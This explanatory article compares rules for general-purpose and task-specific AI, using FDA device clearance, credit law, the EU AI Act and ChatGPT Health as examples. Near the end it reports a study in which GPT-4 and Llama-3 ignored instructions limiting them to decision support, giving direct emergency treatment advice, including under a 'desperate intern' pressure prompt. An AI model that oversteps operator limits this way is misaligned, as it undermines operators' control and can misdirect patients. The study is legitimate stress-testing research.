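# Regulating general-purpose and task-specific AI models: incentives to disclose risks and the use of existing sector rules

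## Two kinds of AI model and the case for two kinds of rule

Artificial intelligence (AI) models fall into two broad kinds. Developers build a task-specific model to do one defined job, such as reading mammograms or scoring loan applications. They train a general-purpose model without a particular job in mind, and it can do many tasks and go into many products. One position in AI policy holds that the two kinds need different rules. On this view, existing medical or lending law can largely govern a model that works only in that field, but a general-purpose model needs rules that give its developer reasons to disclose the risks it knows about and to see that people use the model responsibly. Other proposals would regulate only the uses of AI, regulate the most powerful models directly, or combine the two approaches in one statute.

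### How developers make each kind of model

An email spam filter is a familiar task-specific model. Its developer collects many messages that people have already labelled as spam or legitimate. During training, the model labels each message, and an algorithm compares that label with the human one. When the two differ, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. Engineers call this supervised learning. They hold back some of the labelled messages and later use them to measure how often the model labels unfamiliar messages correctly. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that such a test has an obvious target, because it measures the job the developer trained the model to do.

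Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) explain in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that, with this method, each new task requires a new labelled dataset and a new model. A model can also perform worse on the same task in a new place. They cite one that detected brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre but did significantly worse on similar scans from another.

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind the chatbot ChatGPT, is first trained on data that nobody has labelled. For a language model, the developer gathers text from across the internet, hides words in it and trains the model to fill them in. This method is called self-supervision. The hidden words serve as the correct answers, so the model can train on billions or trillions of examples without anyone marking them. To predict missing words in arbitrary text, the model has to form an internal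 representation of how words relate to one another, which it can then use for many tasks that nobody set during training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The developer may then adapt the model by training it further on chosen examples, which engineers call fine-tuning, or by having people rate its answers and rewarding it for the ones they prefer. Other companies can adapt it too, for instance by fine-tuning it on a large collection of radiological images. Wang and colleagues still count the result as a general-purpose model, because fine-tuning modifies a model that already works, and whoever does it need not know how the original developer built it. The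 original developer also need not know who will adapt the model or for what purpose. Statutes distinguish the two kinds of model in other ways, some by the amount of computation used in training.

### From the developer to the person affected

A model usually reaches people through a chain of organisations. Suppose a developer (the "provider" in EU law) trains a language model. An application builder buys access to the model and turns it into a program that ranks job applications. An employer (the deployer) runs the program on the applications it receives. The applicant may never learn which companies contributed to the result. One company can have several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-5 and also built ChatGPT, which combined several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

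The chain from developer to deployer is short for a task-specific model. The two often create the model together, so both know its purpose and can foresee most of the harm it might do. With a general-purpose model, they may never speak to each other, and information about the model has to pass through the companies between them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes how, under EU law, deployers who must assess an AI system's effect on fundamental rights depend on information from the system's supplier, which in turn relies on the model's developer. The few developers at the top of the chain still have considerable power over it, according to Wang and colleagues, because they have access to the core components and everyone downstream needs what they sell.

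### What a rule can attach to

Legislators can attach a rule to the model, to its use or to the company that develops it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, illustrate each option from American practice:

- **The model.** California's bill SB 1047, which failed by veto in 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than a set quantity of computation.
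- **The use.** A Texas bill of 2025, HB 1709, would have required developers, distributors and larger business users to write impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect a person's access to services such as banking and health care, or to a job.
- **The company.** Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves suggest covering firms that spend more than, say, $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

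The feature that triggers a rule can also differ from the conduct it regulates. For example, a statute might cover companies based on the models they train, but regulate how they vet their staff or guard their secrets.

The term "sector rules" covers the existing law and regulators of one field of activity, such as medical devices, credit or vehicles. These rules attach to uses, and many are older than modern AI. Whether they apply often depends on a product's intended purpose, meaning the use its maker states for it. A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to tell a regulator, customers or the public about a model's risks, tests or failures. Liability makes a firm pay for harm after it happens. Under negligence the firm pays if it failed to take reasonable care to prevent the harm, while under strict liability it pays whether or not it was careful. Both give the firm a reason to act before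 harm happens.

### The argument for two kinds of rule

The case runs as follows:

1. The harms of a task-specific model follow from its purpose.
2. A regulator for that purpose often exists already.
3. The harms of a general-purpose model do not follow from any one purpose.
4. The developer of a general-purpose model knows more than anyone else about what the model can do, how it fails and what safeguards it has.
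5. Left alone, the developer has too little reason to share that knowledge or to govern how others use the model.
6. The law should therefore give the developer reasons to disclose and to govern use, while sector rules go on applying to each use.

Experience supports the link between purpose and harm. Wang and colleagues find much the same concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability across hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening. Regulators in the United States were applying sector frameworks to AI in employment, credit, housing and public benefits years before ChatGPT appeared. The link is weaker where somebody deliberately turns a model against its purpose. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes researchers who set a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. It identified more than 40,000 candidates,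 including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues still prefer targeted law for such models, because the harm is intended or at least foreseeable. Not every task has a regulator, however, and where none exists, legislators would have to create one or extend a neighbouring law.

General-purpose models offer no such starting point. The same model might write a children's story that is unsuitable for children, a legal document that cites nonexistent cases, and computer code with a security hole. Each falls under a different regulator, or none. Some risks fall outside any ordinary field of business. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A medical or banking regulator would have had no reason to run those tests.

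That episode also partly supports the claim that developers know most about their models. Outsiders have limited knowledge of how companies build, test and safeguard the most advanced models, and they know least about models that a company uses only internally. But developers cannot see the settings in which their models will be used. Performance depends on how an application builder adapts the model and how a deployer's staff use it, and Wang and colleagues think many eventual uses are hard or impossible to foresee. A hospital or a bank may therefore know far more than the developer about what an error would do to its patients or customers. The argument relies on both the developer's and the deployer's knowledge, which is why its conclusion is to keep the sector rules in place.

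Bengio and colleagues note that companies have incentives to keep important information proprietary. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they publish, found that they disclose less about risks than about capabilities; their score on risks was 32%. The threat of lawsuits alone may not make them disclose much more. Courts mostly limit liability to foreseeable harm, and Wang and colleagues compare the makers of general-purpose models to telephone makers, whom nobody holds liable for crimes organised over the phone. This concern has led to a search for further incentives, such as disclosure duties, clearer liability and safe harbours, which are legal promises not to penalise a firm for reporting a problem or following a recognised standard.

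### Rival views

People who would regulate only the uses of AI argue that a general-purpose model is the wrong thing to regulate because its many applications share no common harm. A rule for the model can therefore target little except technical properties such as size. Wang and colleagues expect such rules to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", whereas a rule about uses still addresses the harm when the technology changes. They would allow a technical rule only if rules about uses are impractical for the risk in question, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule's benefits outweigh its costs. The Center for AI Policy, which opposes the use-based approach, names the chipmaker NVIDIA and the technology company IBM as supporters of letting airline regulators handle AI in airlines and medical regulators handle AI in medicine.

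A second camp wants to regulate the most capable models, or the companies that make them, directly. Anderljung and colleagues made the main early case for this view in 2023. They defined "frontier" models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Such capabilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards against misuse are hard to make reliable, and the models can spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements that let regulators see what developers are doing, and enforcement, possibly through licences. Disclosure is only one element of this approach, and a bad enough risk assessment could prevent a model's release to the public. Anderljung and colleagues called their scheme one part of a broader set of policies. The Center for AI Policy argued for a central regulator that would place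 stricter requirements on more capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers instead of models, and they do not consider how to regulate narrow systems.

Others would regulate models and uses together. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, joined researchers from the Distributed AI Research Institute, Mozilla and elsewhere in urging the EU to regulate general-purpose AI throughout the product cycle. They argued that those who build and deploy applications lack the access and resources to mitigate every risk passed down to them, and that developers should not be able to escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. A law covering both models and uses can also impose new AI-specific duties on risky uses of task-specific models. Under the two-rule approach, sector law would largely govern those uses.

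### The debate from 2021 to the present

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI Act sorted AI systems by the risk of their application. It contained no specific provisions on general-purpose AI, according to *General-purpose artificial intelligence* (Madiega, 2023). Scientists warned that a law organised around intended purpose would leave a loophole for systems without an intended purpose. The member states' governments tried to close this loophole in December 2022. Certain requirements for high-risk systems would extend to general-purpose AI that might be used inside such systems, with the details to follow in a later act, according to the Council of the EU's press release *General Approach on AI Act* (2022).

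ChatGPT had come out a week earlier, and the debate widened. Madiega lists several academic proposals from this period. Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos suggested a separate risk category for general-purpose AI, with monitoring of systemic risks. Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer wanted the law to concentrate on specific high-risk applications. Alex Engler and Andrea Renda preferred softer commitments from developers, such as a voluntary code of conduct, and clearer responsibilities along the value chain. In June 2023 Parliament adopted a layered approach to general-purpose systems, according to its *Artificial intelligence act*, an official history of the law.

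Then the governments of France, Germany and Italy changed their position. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), opposition to any rules for the underlying models emerged at a technical meeting on 9 November 2023, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* reports that the three governments said in a joint paper that the inherent risks lay in the application of AI, not in the technology. They proposed codes of conduct for the models themselves, at first without sanctions, according to Euractiv (2023). A 36-hour negotiation in early December produced the compromise. The final Act, in force since August 2024, regulates high-risk uses and has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, with extra duties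 for those that pose a "systemic risk". Gstrein and colleagues attribute the separate chapter to the difficulty of fitting a model without a fixed purpose into any one risk category.

In the United States the question is still open. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that the leaders of the House of Representatives were divided in September. The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, called on the leading AI companies to regulate themselves, while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted Congress to act at once. After the November elections, Londono (2026) argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, for light-touch legislation that a sceptical president might sign. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants an enforceable federal framework for frontier developers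 and complains that no existing law requires their safety practices to be adequate to the risks. A proposal in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, falls between these positions. It would create an industry body that all frontier developers would have to obey. The body would enforce its own rules, and a developer could appeal first to a supervising government agency and then to a federal court. Officials in the executive branch are considering an organisation of this type.

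## How existing sector rules govern a task-specific model

Medical device law is a detailed example of how sector rules can govern a task-specific model. Transpara, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, looks for signs of breast cancer in mammograms. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared several versions for sale, and Swedish researchers have tested one in a trial of about 106,000 women. Lenders also face long-standing rules on the models they use, while employers and landlords face fewer such rules.

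### From intended purpose to clearance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and its authority over software depends on what the maker intends the software to do. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), Congress has excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including software for hospital administration, patient records and encouraging a healthy lifestyle. It also excluded some software that advises a doctor, provided the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice.

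ScreenPoint states Transpara's purpose in a paragraph called the indications for use. The FDA (2024) cleared version 2.1.0 as a "concurrent reading aid" for doctors who interpret screening mammograms. The model marks suspicious regions, scores each one from 1 to 100, and rates how likely the whole exam is to show cancer. Under these indications, doctors should not base decisions about a patient solely on its analysis. The stated purpose brings Transpara under device law and determines what ScreenPoint has to test and which older products it can compare Transpara with.

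The next step is to determine the device's risk class. Low-risk devices belong to Class I, moderate-risk devices to Class II and high-risk devices to Class III, for which the maker usually has to produce clinical evidence before selling the device. Transpara is in Class II, like most AI devices, so ScreenPoint could use a lighter procedure called 510(k). The company had to show that its product was "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market in intended use, technology and test performance. It compared version 2.1.0 with its own version 1.7.2. It had earlier compared version 1.7.0 with version 1.6.0, according to FDA documents republished by the software firm Innolitics.

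ScreenPoint tested version 2.1.0 on 10,207 exams that it had not used to develop the model. The exams came from clinics in seven EU countries and the United States. Biopsies had confirmed cancer in 1,350 of them, and most of the women with normal exams had remained free of cancer for at least a year. The company counted a cancer as found only if the model marked the right place in at least one view of the breast.

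With a lower threshold for flagging an exam, any such model finds more cancers but also flags more women without cancer. On ordinary two-dimensional mammograms, Transpara found 97.4% of cancers at a threshold that flagged 30% of exams without cancer, and 80.8% at a threshold that flagged 3% of them.

ScreenPoint also compared the results by ethnicity, age, breast density and type of lesion, and reported no deviations in any group. But some groups were small, such as Asian women, with 57 cancers. At that size, a measured detection rate of 80% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest difference.

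The FDA accepted that the new version was substantially equivalent to the old one, and ScreenPoint could then sell it. Most AI devices reach the American market this way. The Congressional Research Service gave the FDA's total in June 2026 as about 1,450 authorised devices. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 on the FDA's public list in September. Of these, 1,553 had gone through the 510(k) procedure and 1,230 were for radiology.

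### Why a single task makes testing easier

Wang and colleagues identify three properties that regulators can expect from a test of a task-specific model. The test has a self-evident target. Evaluators can define the possible inputs in advance and check that the test covers them. Other people can repeat the test if they have the same inputs, outputs and measures of performance.

Transpara fits this description well. A biopsy establishes whether a woman has cancer, regardless of what the model or the radiologist concluded. The inputs are mammograms from compatible machines, so ScreenPoint could collect examples from each main manufacturer. An outside laboratory with the same images could repeat the calculation. A general-purpose model has no comparable list of inputs. In August, the FDA (2026) asked the public how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI, and noted that these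 devices may bring risks that other AI devices do not.

A model with a single task can still be poorly tested, though. The brain tumour model that did significantly worse on scans from another medical centre had only one task, but its inputs varied more from place to place than its first results showed.

A model's prediction target can also be clearly defined but wrong for its purpose. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. The model predicted each patient's cost of care about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the model underestimated how much help Black patients needed. Although a regulator who checked only the cost predictions would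 have found little wrong with the model, the researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### What happened when radiologists used the model

A test on stored images cannot show how radiologists will respond to the model's marks or whether patients will be better off. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported a randomised trial that addressed both points. The trial used Transpara 1.7.0, according to *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026).

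Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, the model sorted the mammograms for reading by either one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. In both groups, 98.5% of the women without cancer correctly received a negative result, so the better detection did not bring more false alarms. The radiologists in the AI group had fewer mammograms to read.

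The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the control group, which is 12% fewer, or about eleven cases in a group of some 53,000 women. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. It did meet a weaker standard that the researchers had set in advance, ruling out an increase of 20% or more.

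The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 participants, in which screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 without it. The difference was just short of statistical significance. The later result on detection is consistent with this, although both come from the same trial.

The Swedish screening programme used Transpara in a way that the US clearance does not describe. Under the clearance, doctors may use version 1.7.0 as an aid while they read a mammogram, whereas in Sweden the model's score helped decide how many radiologists would read the image. The Swedish trial is therefore weaker evidence about an American clinic where one doctor reads every mammogram with the model's help.

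Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals for every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had a link to a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated just three for their effect on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Lunde attributes this partly to the clearing of devices by comparison with older ones, under the 510(k) procedure. That procedure can provide good evidence that a model does its task, but usually much less evidence that patients benefit.

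### Changes and failures after clearance

The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service. AI models change more often than most hardware. For version 2.1.0, ScreenPoint altered Transpara's algorithms and added a comparison with the patient's earlier mammograms. It tested this feature on 5,724 exams and applied for another clearance, which took 153 days. The company obtained seven clearances between 2018 and 2024, according to the 510k Database, a website that copies FDA records.

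Since 2022 the law has allowed a company to seek permission for some changes to a device in advance. Its application can include a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes it intends to make and how it will assess them. The company can then make those changes without a new application, provided the device remains safe and effective. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) advises makers of AI devices on what to put in the plan. Version 2.1.0 of Transpara had no such plan. Even when a change needs no FDA review, the manufacturer must approve and document it internally.

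Manufacturers must also report failures. A company has 30 days to tell the FDA after it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if it happened again (eCFR, *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*). For some urgent cases the deadline is five days, according to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*.

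These duties are better suited to a device that breaks, such as a pump, than to a model with a known error rate. At the strictest threshold in ScreenPoint's test, Transpara missed about a fifth of the cancers. If a woman develops cancer a year after a clear mammogram, the clinic may have no reason to suspect the software. One missed cancer also can't show that the model has become less accurate, because that requires comparing its results with diagnoses across many patients.

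The FDA has started to arrange such checks. ECRI (2026), a healthcare safety non-profit, announced on 3 December that the agency had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in practice. Two weeks earlier, ECRI was still seeking hospitals to help develop a method, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI's Marcus Schabacker urged hospitals to decide, when they buy a device, how they would detect a failure and who could take the device offline.

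It is uncertain whether the FDA has enough legal power for this work. In the agency's 2026 budget, Congress ordered it to report on any new authority it would need to oversee devices after deployment. According to the Congressional Research Service, some people consider the existing powers adequate because the law is flexible enough to let the FDA exempt some types of Class II device from notification before sale. The agency had considered such exemptions for several kinds of AI radiology device. It has also taken what the Congressional Research Service calls a "somewhat deregulatory approach" in its recent guidance on wellness products and on software that advises doctors.

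### How credit law governs a scoring model

An American lender can use a model to score loan applications without a regulator's prior approval, and the main rules concern the decisions it makes with the model. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. It also entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender cannot just reply that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The lender therefore has to choose a model that lets it work out which facts about the applicant lowered the score.

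Bank supervisors also set expectations for models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which advised banks to have people who had not built a model check its design, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. As with a mammogram, the outcome is eventually known, since the borrower either repays the loan or does not. But the comparison is less complete because a bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

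Federal enforcement of discrimination law has become narrower. A model can put one group at a disadvantage without using race or sex as an input, for example by relying on where applicants live. Lawyers call this disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump directed federal agencies, in the executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. The order did not repeal the duty to give reasons, which Congress wrote into the Act.

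States can still enforce their own laws. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest Operations. The state had alleged, among other things, that the company failed to test its AI underwriting for unfair effects on Black and Hispanic applicants. How well credit law protects applicants from a discriminatory model may therefore depend increasingly on which state they live in.

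### Fields and harms without a clear regulator

No federal agency clears a hiring model or a tenant-screening model before use. Discrimination law covers both, but it is usually enforced only after somebody complains, and applicants often do not know that a model was involved in the decision. Private lawsuits have filled some of the gap. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the company that supplied the screening software rather than the employers that used it. A federal court in California ruled in July 2024 that the case could go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, but it did not decide whether the software discriminated.

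Hiring models are also harder to test than medical ones, because recruitment has no equivalent of a biopsy to confirm whether a model was right. An employer can measure how closely a model reproduces its managers' past choices, but those choices may have been discriminatory. A regulator for the field would first have to decide what a good result is.

Some harms can go unaddressed because neither of two regulators fully covers them. The model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied helped health systems allocate places in a care programme rather than diagnose patients. That task is close to the administrative work that Congress has excluded from device law. A device regulator might regard unequal access to care as a matter for civil rights officials, who may have no routine for testing software.

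The same program can also face different rules depending on how its maker describes it. An app that encourages better sleep may count as a wellness product, while one that uses the same measurements to diagnose a sleep disorder is a medical device. Basing the rules on intended purpose often makes sense because people act differently on a diagnosis than on general encouragement, but it also gives companies a reason to make modest claims about their products.

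### The United Kingdom's reliance on existing regulators

The United Kingdom has made sector rules the basis of its AI policy. In its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government decided against a new AI regulator. It asked existing regulators to apply five non-statutory principles within their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. The medicines and devices regulator would apply them to a product like Transpara, and the Financial Conduct Authority would apply them to lenders.

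The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, examined this plan in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) and found that large parts of the economy, such as recruitment, had no regulator or only partial regulation. In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to help regulators develop AI expertise, but three months later the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the sum "clearly insufficient".

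Recruitment has no regulator of its own, but the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, has audited several suppliers of AI recruitment tools. It published its findings in November 2024. Some tools allowed recruiters to filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names. The office made almost 300 recommendations. It could examine the tools because they processed personal data, but data protection law does not cover every question about how well a hiring model works.

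The Labour government elected in July 2024 said it would legislate for the developers of the most powerful models, which would leave task-specific models with the sector regulators. It had not introduced such a bill by the end of 2025. Two other steps build on the existing regulators. In October 2025 the government proposed an "AI Growth Lab", in which companies could test products while regulators temporarily relaxed some of their rules. The medicines and devices regulator had already set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

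### The EU's additional duties

The EU has added AI-specific duties to its sector rules because, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, existing legislation offers some protection but is "insufficient to address the specific challenges AI systems may bring". The Commission gives the example of a person who suspects unfair treatment in a hiring decision or an application for public benefits but cannot find out why the AI system reached its result.

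The Act lists uses that it treats as high-risk, including software that sorts job applications, credit scoring that can deny somebody a loan, and AI safety components in products such as surgical robots. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and achieve appropriate accuracy. For a medical device, these duties apply in addition to device law. In recruitment, which otherwise has no checks before sale, they would introduce them.

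The rules for a technology can depend on where it is used. The EU AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools but treats it as high-risk elsewhere. Legislators deliberately made this distinction in a single statute, so it does not depend on which regulator has jurisdiction.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety law, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until December 2027, European job applicants have to rely mainly on data protection and discrimination law. There is also no evidence yet on whether the additional duties work better than sector rules alone.

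General duties also have a drawback, because the same requirement can be useful in one field and pointless in another. An explanation of the model's output may help a radiologist who has time to consider it, but it is of little use in a self-driving car that has to brake at once. Someone who knows the field has to decide what "appropriate accuracy" means for each product.

Defenders of sector regulation argue that a new AI agency would lack the expertise and tested remedies of existing regulators. The FDA official who signed Transpara's clearance leads a team that works on mammography and ultrasound. The FDA also has files on earlier devices and a system for reporting injuries, and it can keep an unsafe product off the market. A new agency would have to build or borrow all of this. The argument is persuasive for medical devices and, to a lesser extent, for credit. It is much weaker for hiring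 and tenant screening, which have no specialist regulator. Legislators could give those fields to an existing discrimination or data protection authority, but it would need the staff and legal power to test models before anyone complains.

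## What happens when a general-purpose model enters a regulated field

American device law covers Transpara because ScreenPoint states a medical purpose for it. OpenAI has avoided stating one for ChatGPT Health, a chatbot it launched in January 2026. Users can upload their health records and ask the chatbot to explain a test result or help them prepare for an appointment. Someone with chest pain can also ask it what is wrong. In its announcement, OpenAI described the product as a support for medical care that is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

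### Where the chatbot drops out of device law

The disclaimer matters because American law defines a medical device as a product intended for use in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A product not intended for these uses is not a medical device, so its maker does not have to establish a risk class, compare it with an older device or submit test results, even if many people use it to diagnose themselves. Two days after the launch, McCarty (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide* that generative AI had so far largely avoided FDA oversight.

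The separate exclusion for software that advises doctors does little to help a chatbot for patients. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) point out in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* that the FDA has said it would treat decision-support software for patients and caregivers as a device and, in most cases, regulate it. ChatGPT Health's regulatory status therefore depends mainly on what OpenAI says the product is for.

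Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) that this statement should not settle the matter. The FDA can infer a product's intended use from other evidence, including its design and what the maker knows about how customers use it. OpenAI has acknowledged that users routinely ask its ordinary chatbot health questions. Martin and Peile treat ChatGPT Health's lack of safeguards against diagnostic use as part of its design, and therefore as evidence of what OpenAI intends.

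Taken far enough, this reading would also make a search engine a medical device, since its owner knows that people look up their symptoms. Martin and Peile distinguish the chatbot because it bases its answers on the user's own records, so users are more likely to take them as advice about their own case. Their argument is stronger for ChatGPT Health than for a general chatbot that happens to receive a medical question.

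The share of models' answers to medical queries that carried a warning fell from 26% in 2022 to 1% in 2025, according to a study described by eMarketer, a market research firm. eMarketer's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots* reports that ECRI put the misuse of health chatbots at the top of its list of health technology hazards for 2026.

### What regulators have said about the boundary

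The FDA's 2026 guidance on wellness products gives more weight to a maker's claims. In 2025, the agency treated products that estimate blood pressure as medical devices by their nature. Under the new guidance, whether a product is a device depends on its intended use, claims and risk, and no bodily measurement automatically makes it one, according to the law firm Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026).

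In its August discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA considered rating the risk of each device function on two scales. One runs from giving information to acting without supervision, and the other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. A program that explains a cholesterol result would presumably rate low on both, and one that changes insulin doses by itself would rate high.

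The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices does not determine which chatbots are devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls this a critical threshold issue for developers. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says the paper changes no policy and does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers. Business groups want to keep the current boundary between devices and other software. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the FDA not to call software a "device" if it falls outside the statutory definition.

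In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation also applies according to a product's intended purpose, which it defines by what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in sales material and in its clinical evaluation. This wording gives European regulators less room than the FDA has to infer a medical purpose from how people use a product. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that general-purpose models come with a statement that people should not use them for clinical decisions, that the public increasingly does so anyway, and that the models would probably fail the requirements for devices if those applied. Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025), in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck*, point to documented harms, including suicides, and argue that chatbots that act as therapists belong under medical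 regulation.

A company can bring a general-purpose model back under device law by giving it a narrow medical purpose. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc in December 2025 that the company describes as the first such device to use language models that talk to patients. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM Medical Device* explains that the product is available only on prescription and records blood sugar, meals and symptoms. It also carries out insulin instructions that a doctor has written, so the language model does not determine the dose.

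### How unregulated models answered medical emergencies

Weissman and colleagues tested whether 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 would keep to unregulated decision support when told to. They first told each model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office and that, because the FDA had not authorised it, it must support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it.

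The researchers then asked the models for advice on preventive care and on an emergency in each of five specialties. The emergencies were cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, acute stroke and opioid overdose. They made each request five times, so each model gave 25 preventive care answers and 25 emergency answers. They counted an emergency answer as device-like if it gave a specific diagnosis or treatment, because FDA guidance treats software that directs urgent decisions as a device.

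Both models' final answers on preventive care followed the rules. In the emergencies, all of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama-3's were device-like, even without any attempt to trick the models. Adding 48 examples of permitted and forbidden advice, taken word for word from the FDA's guidance, did not change the overall rates. The researchers also tried a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. With this plea and the short instruction, 80% of GPT-4's answers and 36% of Llama-3's were device-like.

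Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, although their examples include Llama-3 recommending aspirin for anaphylaxis and for an opioid overdose, and aspirin is not a standard treatment for either. Some of the advice, such as giving antibiotics intravenously, was suitable only for trained staff, but bystanders should follow other advice, such as giving naloxone after an overdose. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would have withheld the naloxone advice too, which suggests that the regulatory line is a poor guide to what advice a model should give in an emergency.

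The experiment tested two models that are now old and tried to restrain them only with written instructions, which newer models may follow better. Its finding about the law is more durable. A maker can truthfully disclaim a medical purpose for a product that readily gives medical directions. Weissman and colleagues suggest that regulators may need a way to authorise "generalized" decision support without tying it to one condition, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how best to assess the safety of something so broad.

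### What Microsoft's diagnostic results tell a regulator

General-purpose models have become good at diagnosis, a task their makers disclaim. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on actual emergency cases. Researchers from Harvard Medical School and a Boston hospital published the findings in *Science* in April 2026.

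Microsoft has tested MAI-DxO, a system that directs a general-purpose language model to act as a panel of doctors. The panel proposes diagnoses and chooses which questions to ask and tests to order. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes an early version of the test, built from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI system being tested starts with a short case summary and has to request everything else. A separate model has the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request.

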